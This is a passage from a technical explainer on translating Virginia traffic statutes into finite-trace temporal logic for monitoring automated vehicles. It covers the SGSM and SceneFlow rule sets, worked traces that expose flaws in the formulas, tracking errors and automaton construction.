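| 3 | 46.2-802 | In the rightmost lane, do not steer right | G((*isInRightLane* ∧ ¬*isJunction*) → *isNotSteerRight*) |
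| 4 | 46.2-816 | Do not drive faster than *S* within 4 m of a vehicle ahead | G(*isNearColl* → ¬*isFasterThanS*) |
| 5 | 46.2-816 | When the gap shrinks from 4–7 m to under 4 m, release the throttle | G((*isSuperNear* ∧ ¬*isNearColl* ∧ X *isNearColl*) → X *isNoThrottle*) |
| 6 | 46.2-888 | Do not stop without a reason | G((¬*isStopped* ∧ *clear* ∧ X *clear*) → X ¬*isStopped*) |
| 7 | 46.2-804 | Do not straddle lanes for more than *T* seconds | ¬F(*isMultipleLanes* ∧ ¬*isJunction* in *N* successive states) |
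| 8 | 46.2-833 | Leave a junction within *T* seconds | ¬F(*isOnlyJunction* in *N* successive states) |
| 9 | 46.2-821 | Stop at a stop sign before passing it | see below |

In rule 6, *clear* stands for four conditions: no vehicle within 4 metres in the lane, none between 4 and 7 metres, no red light and no stop sign. For rules 7 and 8, SGL has a shorthand for nested X operators. At 2 Hz, a 5-second limit makes *N* equal to 10.

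Several of these formulas are stricter or looser than the law. In rule 3, any steering to the right counts, so a car that follows a right-hand bend in the rightmost lane breaks the rule. All three driving systems that Toledo tested broke it on every route, which by the standard of Esterle and colleagues suggests a faulty formula. The query behind rule 4 matches any vehicle within 4 metres in the same lane, whether ahead or behind. Unless the graph records such distances only for vehicles ahead, a driver would be at fault for being tailgated.

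One violation also makes a formula false for the whole recording, however well the car drives afterwards. *The SGSM framework*, a journal version by Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, adds a way to reset a rule after a violation, so that the monitor can count violations and measure how long each one lasts.

### The stop-sign formula

Rule 9 is the most intricate of the nine:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\neg\textit{hasStop} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\textit{hasStop}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\textit{hasStop}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\textit{isStopped} \vee \mathbf{G}\,\textit{hasStop}))\big)$$

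The precondition is true only in the state just before a sign begins to control the car's lane. From the next state on, the sign must keep controlling the lane until either the car has stopped or the sign controls the lane for the rest of the recording.

The table applies the formula to seven short drives. Each digit stands for one state, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Drive | *hasStop* | *isStopped* | Formula |
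|---|---|---|---|
| a. Stops, then passes the sign | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | true |
| b. Never stops | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | false |
| c. Recording ends on the approach | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | true |
| d. First stops one state after passing | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 | true |
| e. First stops two states after passing | 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | false |
| f. Recording starts after the sign appears; never stops | 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | true |
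| g. Sign missing from one state; car stops properly | 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 | false |

The last disjunct, G *hasStop*, is needed for drive c, where the recording ends while the car is still rolling towards the sign. It makes the postcondition equivalent to *hasStop* W *isStopped*, so the car has not broken the rule. Weak until (W) is also why the driver waiting behind the school bus was not counted as a violator.

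Drive d should fail but passes, because U does not require *hasStop* to hold in the state where the car stops. A car that runs past the sign and is stationary in the next state therefore satisfies the formula. This contradicts Toledo's own description, in which the car must stop after *hasStop* becomes true and before it becomes false again. The automaton in the dissertation has a transition for this case, labelled "¬hasStop & isStopped".

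The practical effect depends on the sampling rate. Toledo checked the rules at 2 Hz, so a car has up to half a second to stop after the sign no longer applies. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, can travel up to a metre in that time, compared with about one centimetre at 20 Hz. Replacing *isStopped* with (*hasStop* ∧ *isStopped*) removes this extra time at any sampling rate and leaves the verdicts on drives a, b and c unchanged.

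In drive f, the sign already controls the lane when the recording starts. The precondition requires a change from false to true, which never occurs, so the car can run the sign without violating the formalised rule. A tester should start the ego vehicle far enough back for the recording to capture this change.

Toledo names two legal requirements that the formula misses. First, the formula does not check where the car stops. *hasStop* is true along the whole approach, so a car that halts in a queue well before the junction and later rolls over the line still satisfies the formula. Adding the proposition *atLine* from the earlier stop-sign example would fix this. Second, the formula does not require separate stops for successive signs along one lane. If *hasStop* stays true from the first sign to the second, the precondition occurs only once and one stop is enough for both.

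### What perfect data hides

In SGSM's simulator version, the graph generator reads the position of every vehicle, lane and sign directly from CARLA rather than from camera images. This is useful for testing because the evaluator adds no perception errors of its own. The driving system, however, relies on its sensors and may have different information. Toledo notes that the generator does not remove hidden objects, so a pedestrian behind a truck appears in the graph. The car could then violate a rule about pedestrians by not responding to someone its sensors could not detect.

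On a real road, the graph would come from sensors and contain mistakes. The effect of a missed object depends on how the proposition tests its set. *hasStop* is true when a set is non-empty, so if the software never detects the sign, it never applies the rule and doesn't report a car that runs the sign. *isInRightLane* is true when the set of lanes further to the right is empty. If the software misses a lane there, it places the car in the rightmost lane and wrongly applies rule 3.

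Brief errors can do as much harm. In drive g, the software stops detecting the sign for one state during the approach. Under the formula, this counts as passing the sign without stopping, and the proper stop two states later cannot undo the violation. Tests that use only simulator data will not reveal this problem. A monitor for real cars would have to smooth *hasStop* over several states before evaluating the formula.

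Even with perfect data, it can be unclear which vehicles are in "the same lane" at an intersection. Lanes merge and cross there, and the graph may represent them as dozens of short segments. A turning car can be on several of these segments at once.

### Reasonable and prudent

Section 46.2-816 of the Virginia code forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent". The 4 and 7 metres in SGSM's rules come from an earlier scene-graph tool, which labelled them "near collision" and "super near". These distances are very lenient, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) can follow 5 metres behind another without breaking rule 4. Under a German rule of thumb, which the survey by Manas and colleagues cites as one basis for formalising "sufficient distance", the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading, or 27 metres at that speed. None of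 the three driving systems broke rule 4, but a tester can infer little from this about whether they kept a prudent distance.

The Virginia statute also requires drivers to consider the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. *Scene Flow Specifications* suggests that the graph generator could take these factors into account when deciding whether to draw a "too close" edge. The formula is then simply G ¬*tooClose*, but it leaves the judgement of what is reasonable to the generator. It is also too strict, because it forbids being too close even for a moment, whereas the statute is about following, which means staying behind the same vehicle for some time.

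Courts are the best authority on thresholds where they have ruled, but some researchers use human behaviour instead. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor whose designers examined hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car typically drifts sideways before it interferes with others. Another project allows 5 per cent above the speed limit, to match how the police enforce it. Such thresholds make a rule workable, but they test whether a car drives as people usually do, and people often break the law.

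Toledo deals with the uncertainty by testing several values. For rule 7 he used limits of 5, 10 and 15 seconds, because lane changes in studies averaged 4.6 seconds and lasted up to 13.3. He used the same limits for rule 8, starting from 5 seconds because a left turn across a four-lane road takes that long at 10 miles per hour. The choice can change the result. TCP broke rule 8 on eight of ten routes with the 5-second limit and on none with the 10-second limit. Reporting results for a range of thresholds is more honest than picking one, because readers can see which findings depend on the threshold.

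Some laws cannot be made precise by choosing a threshold. Virginia, for example, defines reckless driving as driving "so as to endanger the life, limb, or property of any person". Toledo counts this among the few provisions worded too imprecisely to formalise at all.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Step 2 of the German method puts exceptions into the precondition. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, put them into the postcondition. Their example is the duty to stop at a red light, with an exception for a driver who must make way for an ambulance. With shortened names, the formula is

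$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{atIntersection} \wedge \textit{red}) \rightarrow ((\textit{beforeLine} \wedge \textit{stopped}) \vee (\textit{ambulanceBehind} \wedge \textit{crossesLine}))\big)$$

A car at a red light must stand before the line, unless it crosses the line with an ambulance behind it. The formula has no deadline and no F ("eventually") operator, so the car must already be standing in the first state where *atIntersection* is true. *atIntersection* must be true only on the last stretch before the line, or every car that brakes normally for a red light will fail.

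In the simple case, an exception can go in either the precondition or the postcondition, because "if *p* and not *e*, then *q*" is logically equivalent to "if *p*, then *q* or *e*". The choice matters when a tester counts how often a test exercised the rule. If the exception is in the precondition, a drive with an ambulance provides no evidence about the red-light rule, but if it is in the postcondition, the same drive counts as one in which the rule applied and the car obeyed it. Testers who report such counts need to use one form throughout.

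An exception works when the law states which rule gives way, but sometimes it does not. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way over traffic that joins it. Where a lane ends, the zipper rule requires drivers in the continuing lane to let drivers from the ending lane merge alternately. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO does not make the zipper rule an exception to the right-of-way rule, so the two contradict each other. Courts often divide the blame when a zipper merge ends in a crash. No formula can remove this conflict, so a tester has to decide which rule takes precedence.

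A rulebook records such decisions systematically, as a list of rules with an order of priority. Manas and colleagues describe several versions. In the original proposal, ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians rank above traffic law, and traffic law ranks above local customs. Suppose a car can either hit an obstacle or cross a solid line to avoid it. Crossing breaks the lower-ranked rule, so under the rulebook the car should cross. In a later version, any two rules must either be ranked one above the other or share the same level, so that the order never leaves a conflict unresolved. The order may have to change from country to country. For example, the original proposal treats zipper merging as a custom, but in Germany it is law.

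Rulebooks suit path-planning software better than they suit test evaluators. A planner can choose, from several possible paths, the one that breaks the least important rules, but an evaluator has only a recording of one path. Excusing a car for crossing a solid line would require showing that every alternative was worse, and the recording does not contain the alternatives. A tester can rerun the scene in a simulator to look for a lawful alternative, or write the common cases into the formula as exceptions.

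### Translation by language models

Formalising even part of a traffic code by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave models two worked examples and asked them to translate each rule step by step into metric temporal logic, which is related to LTLf but includes time limits. The researchers intended a person to correct the output.

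A more recent test is Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. It used 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated each rule into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the researchers checked by hand whether the program ran and matched the rule. They compared three methods:

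| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rule in ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 |
| Rule rewritten in a simplified, more regular English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 |
| Four-stage prompt without examples | 15 of 20 |

The four-stage prompt has the model identify who must do what and under which conditions, describe the traffic scene in words, write the logic, and present the result with an explanation. The second stage supplies facts that the law leaves implicit, for instance that a solid line can separate opposing traffic. Simplifying the English beforehand did not help. The three methods failed on different rules, and at least one was right for 17 of the 20, so a reviewer choosing among all three outputs would have done better than any one method.

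The errors follow the division between codification and concretization. Some were errors in logical structure, such as "and" instead of "or" for a lane marked for going straight ahead or turning left. Zin and colleagues also report that the model did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority. For vague terms, it often produced a predicate such as *safe_distance* without defining what distance is safe. It also tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a plain prohibition with no "until", partly because Prolog has no temporal operators. The study therefore does not measure how well a model would translate rules into LTLf, which has the until operator U.

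The percentages are also out of date. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.1, which appeared in 2025, and a current model would probably make fewer structural mistakes. The sample is small, and the best method's lead comes from only three or four rules. Better models will not remove the problem of vague terms, because the number the formula needs is not in the legal text.

In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues warn that language models can invent rules or misread exceptions, which is unacceptable in a car that interprets the law as it drives. They describe a safer arrangement in which legal experts write rules in restricted English and an ordinary program converts them into logic. The conversion is then reliable, but the experts remain responsible for the content, and they also make mistakes, as the late stop in drive d shows. A reviewer can test any formula with little effort by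 running it on a few short traces, some lawful and some not, before using it to judge a driving system.

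## Yielding rules and keeping track of the same vehicle

The nine SGSM rules describe the ego vehicle and whatever is near it, but right-of-way rules concern one particular other vehicle over several states. Suppose a tester writes the duty to give way at a junction as *waiting U ¬otherCarAtJunction*. If another car pulls up as the first drives off, *otherCarAtJunction* stays true, and the formula makes the ego vehicle wait for a car that arrived after the ego vehicle did. The tester meant it to wait only until the first car had left, but *otherCarAtJunction* is only true or false, so it cannot identify a particular car.

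### A van and then a car

The researchers behind SGSM, Trey Woodlief, Felipe Toledo, Matthew Dwyer and Sebastian Elbaum, show the problem with the rule on following distance in *Scene Flow Specifications*. Since G ¬*tooClose* forbids even a moment of closeness, an obvious repair is to require that the closeness last, here for two successive states:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{tooClose} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\textit{tooClose})$$

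In one example, the ego vehicle is close behind a van, changes lane to overtake it, and is then close behind a car in the other lane.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| relSet(Ego, *too close*) | {Van 1} | {Car 1} |
| *tooClose*: is the set non-empty? | true | true |

The formula is false, although the ego vehicle followed neither vehicle for two states. The query returned the right vehicle each time, but the formula tested only whether the returned set was non-empty, not which vehicle it contained. Requiring ten states instead of two would make the error rarer but would not remove it, since a driver in dense traffic can be close to one vehicle after another.

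A tester could define a separate proposition for each vehicle, such as *tooCloseVan1* and *tooCloseCar1*, and write one formula for each. LTLf can therefore express the rule for any fixed set of vehicles, such as those in a finished recording, but a tester cannot use it to write the rule once, before knowing which vehicles will appear. The number of formulas also grows quickly, and a rule about two vehicles at a junction needs 12 × 11 × 3 = 396 formulas for a recording with 12 vehicles and three junctions.

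### Symbolic entities

SceneFlow, the language that the four researchers propose, keeps the LTLf operators and SGSM's graph queries and adds variables to the queries. They call such a variable a symbolic entity. It stands for the same vehicle, lane or junction throughout an evaluation. With a symbolic entity *e*, the proposition becomes

$$\textit{tooCloseTo}(e) \;=\; |\,\text{relSet}(\text{Ego}, \textit{too close}) \cap \{e\}\,| > 0$$

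and the rule becomes

$$\forall e:\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{tooCloseTo}(e) \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\textit{tooCloseTo}(e))$$

In SceneFlow, the author of a rule writes only the part after G. The language supplies the rest. For a formula φ with entities $e_1$ to $e_n$ and a trace whose states run from 0 to *m*, the definition is

$$\forall i_1,\dots,i_n \in [0,m]:\ \forall e_1 \in V_{i_1} \cup \{\bot\}: \dots \forall e_n \in V_{i_n} \cup \{\bot\}:\ \varphi$$

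where $V_i$ is the set of nodes in the scene graph of state *i*. Each entity can thus be any node that appears at any time in the recording. The monitor also begins a fresh evaluation of φ at every state, which does the work of G. For the van and the car, this gives four evaluations with a defined vehicle:

| Start | *e* | *tooCloseTo(e)* in state 1 | *tooCloseTo(e)* in state 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
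| State 1 | Van 1 | true | false | no violation |
| State 1 | Car 1 | false | not needed | no violation |
| State 2 | Van 1 | | false | no violation |
| State 2 | Car 1 | | true | still open |

If the ego vehicle is still close to the car in a third state, the last evaluation ends in a violation. If the recording stops after state 2, the monitor discards that evaluation. SceneFlow reports a violation only when no continuation of the recording could prevent one, so it is more lenient than the LTLf definition about duties still open when the recording ends. It therefore does not penalise a driver who is still waiting, but a duty to act "eventually" can never produce a violation, because a longer recording might always have contained the act.

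The symbol ⊥ means that an entity is undefined. The monitor uses it when an evaluation has begun but does not yet depend on which vehicle fills a role. Any set operation or size comparison that involves ⊥ gives ⊥. Logical connectives still give true or false when ⊥ cannot change the result, so "false and ⊥" is false, and "if false then ⊥" is true. When the result depends on the missing entity, the monitor branches and tries each candidate. It also keeps a branch in which the entity stays undefined, and drops that branch without a verdict if no step is possible. ⊥ differs from the "inconclusive" verdict of runtime verification, which concerns an unknown future rather than an unfilled role.

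Each entity in a formula also has a type, such as vehicle, bicycle, lane or junction, which prevents the monitor from treating a stop sign as a driver. In the eight rules the paper writes out, an entity must also be visible when the monitor first assigns it, because a driver cannot begin to yield to a car that is not visible.

After that, the entity must never disappear from the graph:

$$V_{i-1} \subseteq V_i \quad \text{for every state } i \ge 1$$

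If the van turns off the road, its node stays in the graph so that queries can still refer to it. The graph then needs a rule for what to record about a vehicle that is out of sight. *Scene Flow Specifications* lets static facts persist, such as which lane merges into which. Dynamic facts, such as the colour of a traffic light, do not persist, so the graph must not carry over their old values. The paper leaves the full classification to whoever builds the graph generator.

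### The first-come rule

The formula for yielding to a vehicle that arrived earlier has two vehicles, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and a junction *j*. With shortened names, its precondition is

$$\big(\textit{at}(e_1,j) \wedge \neg\textit{at}(e_2,j) \wedge \textit{hasStop}(e_2)\big) \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\big(\textit{at}(e_1,j) \wedge \textit{at}(e_2,j)\big)$$

and its postcondition is

$$\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\big((\textit{at}(e_2,j) \wedge \neg\textit{fullyIn}(e_2,j))\ \mathbf{U}\ \neg\textit{at}(e_1,j)\big)$$

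The proposition *at* holds when three *isIn* edges link the vehicle to its lane, the lane to its road, and the road to the junction *j*. Both vehicles must be at the same *j*, because otherwise a car waiting two streets away would have priority.

The first bracket of the precondition describes the state just before the second vehicle arrives. The first vehicle is at the junction, the second is not, and a stop sign controls the second. In the next state, both are at the junction. The two states together establish the order of arrival, which a single state could not. The first bracket also rules out the case in which $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the same vehicle, since a vehicle cannot be both at the junction and not at it in the same state. The formula for ambulances lacks this contrast, so it needs an extra condition, *notEqual*.

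The postcondition requires that, starting one state after the arrival, the second vehicle remain at the junction without being fully inside it until the first vehicle is no longer there. Because $e_1$ still refers to the same vehicle, a third car that pulls up in the meantime does not prolong the wait.

The table applies the formula to six short recordings, with vehicle A as $e_1$ and vehicle B as $e_2$. B faces a stop sign. As before, 1 means true and 0 means false.

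| Recording | A at junction | B at junction | B fully in | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. B waits for A | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 | no |
| b. B enters before A has left | 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 | yes |
| c. Recording ends while both wait | 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | no |
| d. B drives straight in; A leaves one state later | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | no |
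| e. B reverses to make room for A | 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | yes |
| f. Both there at the start; B enters first | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | no |

The formula gives the correct result on recordings a and b. It is false on c under the LTLf definition, but SceneFlow discards the open evaluation. Recording d shows a gap like the one in SGSM's stop-sign rule, because the formula does not check the state in which B arrives. As with that rule, the gap matters mainly at low sampling rates. In e, the formula penalises a courteous driver because it requires B to stay at the junction. In f, it misses a violation because the recording started too late, as also happens with the stop-sign rule.

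None of the eight rules written out in the paper refers specifically to the ego vehicle. The last-numbered vehicle is at fault, and since both entities range over all vehicles, one formula checks every driver in the scene. A tester who only needs to check the ego vehicle can fix $e_2$ as that vehicle in advance, which also reduces the number of evaluations.

### What the Virginia statute requires

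*Scene Flow Specifications* assigns this formula to section 46.2-821 and describes it as a rule for "uncontrolled" intersections. The formula requires a stop sign, which is closer to the law than that description. According to the Code of Virginia's *Right-of-Way* article, section 821 applies to drivers who face a stop sign or a yield sign. But the section does not mention who arrived first. A driver at a stop sign must stop and then yield to "any vehicle approaching on such other highway from either direction".

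The two rules give different results at a junction where only the minor road has stop signs. Suppose B stops at the sign on the minor road, and A then approaches at speed on the main road. Section 821 requires B to let A pass, but the formula does not, because A was not at the junction when B arrived. B can therefore pull out in front of A without the evaluator reporting a violation. The formula can also be stricter than section 821, because it makes B wait for any vehicle that arrived earlier, including one on the opposite side of the same road, while section 821 protects only traffic on the other road.

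The first-come rule appears instead in the *Virginia Driver's Manual*, published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The manual's rule for vehicles that arrive from different directions at different times is that "the vehicle that arrives first goes first". The DMV warns that the manual is a general guide and no substitute for the Code. The formula fits an all-way stop, where every driver faces a sign. A car that violates the formula there has departed from the manual's rule, but a tester would have to check separately whether the car has also broken section 821.

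Section 820 covers arrival at "approximately the same time", when the driver on the left must yield to the vehicle on the right. SceneFlow's formula has the same postcondition as the first-come rule but a different precondition:

$$\big(\neg\textit{at}(e_1,j) \wedge \neg\textit{at}(e_2,j) \wedge \textit{hasStop}(e_1) \wedge \textit{hasStop}(e_2)\big) \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\big(\textit{at}(e_1,j) \wedge \textit{at}(e_2,j) \wedge \textit{toRightOf}(e_2,e_1)\big)$$

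Both vehicles are away from the junction in one state and at it in the next. The last proposition has to mean that $e_1$ is on the right of $e_2$, because $e_2$ must wait. An engineer who read the two arguments in reverse would implement the opposite of the law.

This formula also doesn't match its statute, because section 820 applies at uncontrolled intersections and the formula requires stop signs for both vehicles. It does match the manual, which gives the same left-yields-to-right rule for all-way stops. To test section 820, an engineer would replace the two *hasStop* conditions with a proposition that no sign or light controls either vehicle. The engineer would also need to include the exceptions elsewhere in the article. At an uncontrolled T-junction, the driver on the road that ends must yield, and under section 823 a speeding driver forfeits any right of way.

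The formula also translates "approximately the same time" as "between the same two states", so its meaning depends on the sampling rate. If the car on the right reaches an all-way stop a tenth of a second after the car on the left, most drivers would call that a tie and let the car on the right go first. At 20 Hz the two arrivals are two states apart, so the first-come formula applies and requires the car on the right to wait. If it goes first, as the manual advises for a tie, the evaluator reports a violation. At 2 Hz both arrivals will usually fall between the same two states, and the evaluator will then report no violation. A better version would set a tolerance in seconds, convert it to states, and use it in both formulas, so that every pair of arrivals falls under exactly one of them.

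### Four reusable patterns

Engineers find it easier to reason about common patterns than about raw temporal formulas, so SceneFlow has four patterns adapted from an existing catalogue of specification patterns. All four have the form precondition → postcondition. Saha and colleagues later used this form as the starting point for generating tests.

| Pattern | Formula |
|---|---|
| Latching response | (¬*B* ∧ X *B*) → X X *postcondition* |
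| Bounded guarantee | (¬*atHold*(e₂) ∧ X(*priority*(e₁) ∧ *atHold*(e₂))) → X X(*atHold*(e₂) U ¬*priority*(e₁)) |
| Time-bounded relationship | (¬*R*(e₁,e₂) ∧ X *R*(e₁,e₂)) → X ¬(*R*(e₁,e₂) in *N* successive states) |
| Concurrence | (*inJunction*(e) U ¬*inJunction*(e)) → (*inJunction*(e) U (¬*inJunction*(e) ∧ *rightLane*(e))) |

The latching response detects when *B* becomes true and checks the postcondition from that moment. Without the ¬*B*, a monitor that restarts at every state would begin a new check at each state where *B* was true, and would report a single offence many times.

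The general form of a yielding rule is a bounded guarantee that the vehicle without priority must stay at its holding position until the other vehicle no longer has priority. Both arrival rules and the rule for ambulances at junctions have this form. Overtaking rules use a variant in which a condition must hold throughout the manoeuvre, such as keeping a safe distance from a bicycle until the car is in front of it.

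The time-bounded relationship limits how long a relation may hold between two vehicles. It gives the full version of the rule against following too closely, in which *R* means that $e_2$ is too close behind $e_1$ in the same lane while $e_1$ is moving. Because the formula specifies which vehicle is behind, it does not count being tailgated as a violation, which SGSM's query may do. The researchers tested *N* = 10 and *N* = 50, which are 0.5 and 2.5 seconds at 20 Hz.

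The postcondition needs the X in front of it. The paper's list of encoded rules prints the following rule without the X, and no recording can violate that version, because the precondition makes *R* false in the starting state, so *R* cannot hold for *N* successive states from there. The researchers' monitor reported violations of this rule, so their software presumably uses the version with X.

The concurrence pattern requires two things to happen in the same state. In the example, a car that leaves a junction must be in the rightmost lane in the first state outside it. The formula in the table is flawed because, if the car starts outside a junction, the precondition is true at once and the postcondition requires the car to be in the rightmost lane at that moment. Since the monitor starts an evaluation at every state, any car in the left lane of an ordinary road would break the rule. Adding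 *inJunction*(e) to the precondition fixes this. The lane-keeping rule that the researchers build from the pattern avoids the problem because it begins with the car entering the junction.

### How much of the Virginia code needs tracking

To find out how often rules depend on a particular vehicle, the researchers classified all 207 sections of the chapter of the Virginia code that regulates traffic:

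| Group | Sections |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to automated vehicles | 93 |
| Fully expressible in SGSM, without symbolic entities | 87 |
| Partly expressible in SGSM; the rest needs symbolic entities | 8 |
| Expressible only with symbolic entities | 15 |
| Too vague for either language | 4 |

The inapplicable sections include administrative provisions and rules for human drivers, such as a ban on driving more than 13 hours in any 24. Of the 114 applicable sections, SGSM can fully express 87 (76 per cent) and SceneFlow can express 110 (96 per cent). The four that SceneFlow cannot express are catch-all provisions, such as the one on reckless driving. The 23 sections that need symbolic entities make up a fifth of the applicable code and include the rules on yielding, overtaking and following.

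A rule counts as "expressible" here if the language has the operators and variables it needs, even if nobody has written the formula or the published formula doesn't match the law. The paper gives eight formulas. Section 821 counts as expressible, although its published formula tests a different rule. The formula for ambulances is also narrower than its statute. It requires other drivers to hold back at a junction, whereas section 829 requires them to pull over to the edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stop until the ambulance has passed.

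Counting 87 sections as expressible in SGSM also means assuming that the scene graph contains everything they mention. These sections include the right of way of parading troops and of funeral processions under police escort. Both rules are easy to write if the graph has edges for relations such as "belongs to an escorted funeral procession", but somebody would have to build software that recognises these relations.

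Assigning rules to the two groups also takes judgement. The researchers put section 820 among the rules that need tracking and section 824 among those that do not, although both decide priority between two vehicles that arrive at about the same time. They list section 846, on the lane a car takes when it leaves a junction, as expressible in SGSM, but also encode it as an example of a rule that needs symbolic entities. Moving a few sections between groups would change the 76 per cent figure but not the total of 110. The study provides good evidence that a substantial minority of traffic rules refer to the same vehicle over time, but weaker evidence of the exact share.

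### Keeping identities straight outside the simulator

CARLA gives every vehicle a permanent identity, so a symbolic entity in a simulated test always refers to the right one. In a recording from a real car, tracking software has to work out from sensor data that the vehicle in one frame is the vehicle in the next. When it fails, the vehicle's old node stays in the graph, and the same car reappears as a new node. The effect on the first-come rule depends on which vehicle the tracker loses and on whether the graph keeps the old node's last position:

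| Vehicle lost while both are at the junction | Graph drops its position | Graph keeps its position |
|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | It seems to have left. If the second vehicle now enters too early, the evaluator misses it. | It seems never to leave. When the second vehicle lawfully enters, the evaluator reports a violation. |
| Second to arrive | It seems to have abandoned its place. The evaluator reports a driver who is still waiting. | It seems to be waiting still. If it enters too early, the evaluator misses it. |

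A truck that briefly hides one of the two cars has the same effect. Neither way of handling the position is safe in every case, so distinguishing static from dynamic facts does not solve the problem.

*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* shows how often tracks break. Its researchers modified SceneFlow to find driving situations in 850 real 15-second recordings from the public Argoverse 2 dataset. Their graph generator originally gave objects new labels in every frame, so they had to add a tracker before they could use symbolic entities. Of the 4,494 vehicles and other objects with a reference track, 34.1 per cent ended up with two or more separate tracks. On average, the best matching track covered only 63.6 per cent of the time the object was in view.

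These breaks affected the results for some manoeuvres more than others. When the program searched for stretches in which the recording car followed another vehicle within 60 metres, its F1 score was 0.552. This score combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect result. It rose to 0.827 when the researchers accepted any detection at the right time, even if it named the wrong vehicle. The program often named the wrong vehicle in dense traffic and on streets lined with parked cars. For vehicles cutting in from the right, the score was 0.855 whether or not the vehicle had to be the right one.

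A better tracker would improve these results. The system used a single forward camera and an object detector without driving-specific training, and it sometimes detected one pickup truck as both a car and a truck. However, the best graphs took their positions and speeds from the dataset's own annotations, which made the test easier. The program also searched for situations rather than judging drivers, where a false accusation may matter more than a missed example.

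SceneFlow's undefined value, ⊥, could limit the false violations caused by losing track of a vehicle. If the graph generator returned ⊥ for the lost vehicle's position, instead of "not at the junction", any evaluation that depended on that position would end without a verdict. The evaluator would then judge fewer encounters, but it would not report a violation by a waiting driver just because a truck had blocked the view.

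## Checking a recorded trace with a finite automaton

Once a monitor has assigned particular vehicles to the entities in a rule, it has an ordinary LTLf formula to check. It can do this by filling in a table from the last row upwards, as in the pedestrian example, but only after the recording has ended. SGSM and SceneFlow instead translate each formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) before the test begins. A DFA has a fixed set of states, and its next state depends on its current state and on which propositions are true. It begins in a start state and moves once for each state of the trace. The trace satisfies the formula if the DFA finishes in an accepting state.

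Traces and automata both have "states", so from here on "sample" means a state of the trace and "state" means a state of the automaton.

### What the states keep track of

Each state of the automaton corresponds to a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The pedestrian rule, G(*waiting* → F *stopped*), needs only two states. In the first, the rest of the trace must satisfy only the rule itself, and in the second, the car must also stop for a pedestrian who is already waiting. A second waiting pedestrian does not change this state, because one stop satisfies the requirement for both.

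| State | Still to satisfy | Next, if *stopped* | Next, if *waiting* but not *stopped* | Next, if neither | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | the rule | clear | owed | clear | yes |
| Owed | the rule and F *stopped* | clear | owed | owed | no |

On recording C, in which the car stops for the pedestrian, the automaton passes through clear, owed, owed, clear and clear, and accepts. On recording D, which ends one sample before the stop, it passes through clear, clear, clear, owed and owed, and rejects. The table method gave the same verdicts, but here the program had to store only the current state. The translator *ltlf2dfa*, part of the temporal logic toolkit Spot, can label every state with its remaining formula in this way.

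For the general case, De Giacomo and Vardi give a two-stage construction in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*. The first stage produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. Its states are sets of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and it branches wherever the formula offers a choice. A formula has exponentially many sets of subformulas, so this automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The second stage makes it deterministic by following all branches at once. Each state of the resulting DFA is a set of states of the first automaton, so the size can grow exponentially again.

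A short formula shows how the size can become doubly exponential:

$$\mathbf{F}\Big(\mathbf{X}\,\textit{true} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i \leftrightarrow \mathbf{F}(\textit{last} \wedge p_i)\big)\Big)$$

Consider an LTLf formula which states that some earlier sample agrees with the last one on all of the propositions $p_1$ to $p_n$. The formula's length grows only in proportion to *n*. But any sample might turn out to be the last, so the DFA has to keep track of which of the $2^n$ combinations of truth values have already occurred. There are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of these combinations, which is 256 for three propositions and more than four billion for five.

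Traffic rules do not compare samples in this way, but some time limits can also make the DFA very large. Suppose a rule requires *b* to hold exactly three seconds after every *a*. At 20 Hz, the DFA has to track which of the previous 60 samples contained *a*, which takes about $10^{18}$ states. If *b* only has to hold within three seconds, 62 states are enough, because a car that meets the earliest outstanding deadline also meets the later ones. Writing "within" rather than "exactly" therefore keeps the DFA much smaller when either wording is acceptable.

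### Building the automaton

SceneFlow's monitor uses LTLf2DFA, a Python package by Francesco Fuggitti. According to PyPI's *LTLf2DFA*, the package rewrites the formula in first-order logic and passes it to an older program, MONA, which produces a DFA with the fewest possible states. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) explains that this works because first-order logic on finite sequences is as expressive as LTLf and is a fragment of the logic that MONA accepts.

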